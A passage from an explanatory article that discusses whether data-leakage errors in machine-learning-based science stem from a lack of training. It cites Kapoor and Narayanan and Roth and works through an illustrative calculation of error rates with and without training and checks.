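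### Is lack of training the cause?

Researchers disagree about whether errors are common because training is rare, as the surveys might suggest. Apicella and colleagues take roughly this view when they blame push-button tools. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan write that such failures are not a sign of careless researchers and that nobody is immune. Narayanan, a computer scientist, has had several in his own applied work and expects to have more. He and Kapoor attribute the failures to the difficulty of evaluating models, complex code without common standards, and the pressure to publish.

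Roth goes further and writes that the gap "is not knowledge. It is enforcement", because textbooks and papers have explained how to prevent the common leaks for more than a decade. That doesn't follow, because an explanation in a machine-learning journal doesn't help physicists or biologists who have never read one, and the surveys suggest that many haven't. Roth also notes that reporting checklists failed to keep results affected by leakage out of a meta-analysis on depression. But the checklists he names date from 2023 and 2025, and many of the studies in the meta-analysis were probably done too early to use them.

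The evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan's view is that experts make these mistakes as well. Their list includes papers on computer security, whose authors can certainly program, and the A-Lab team included specialists in machine learning. This shows that expertise is not enough. It doesn't show that training is useless, and a simple calculation suggests how both sides could be right. Suppose an analysis has ten steps, and an untrained scientist has a 10% chance of making a serious error at each. Training halves that chance, and a check by a second person or a program catches 70% of the errors that remain. If the steps are independent, the share of analyses with at least one uncaught error is:

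| | No check | With a check |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained scientist | 65% | 26% |
| Trained scientist | 40% | 14% |

The rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. In this example, training makes a large difference, but a trained scientist working alone still gets two in five analyses wrong. Someone who saw only those failures might conclude that training didn't help.

Trained scientists and automated checks also catch different mistakes. A program can compare two lists of dishes more reliably than a person can, but it takes someone who knows the experiment to see that a blood-pressure drug reveals the diagnosis, or that a shrimp virus should not be found in an adrenal tumour. People can learn to look for such mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan's project grew out of a graduate seminar on the limits of prediction, which Narayanan taught with the sociologist Matthew Salganik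 in 2020 and Kapoor took as a student.
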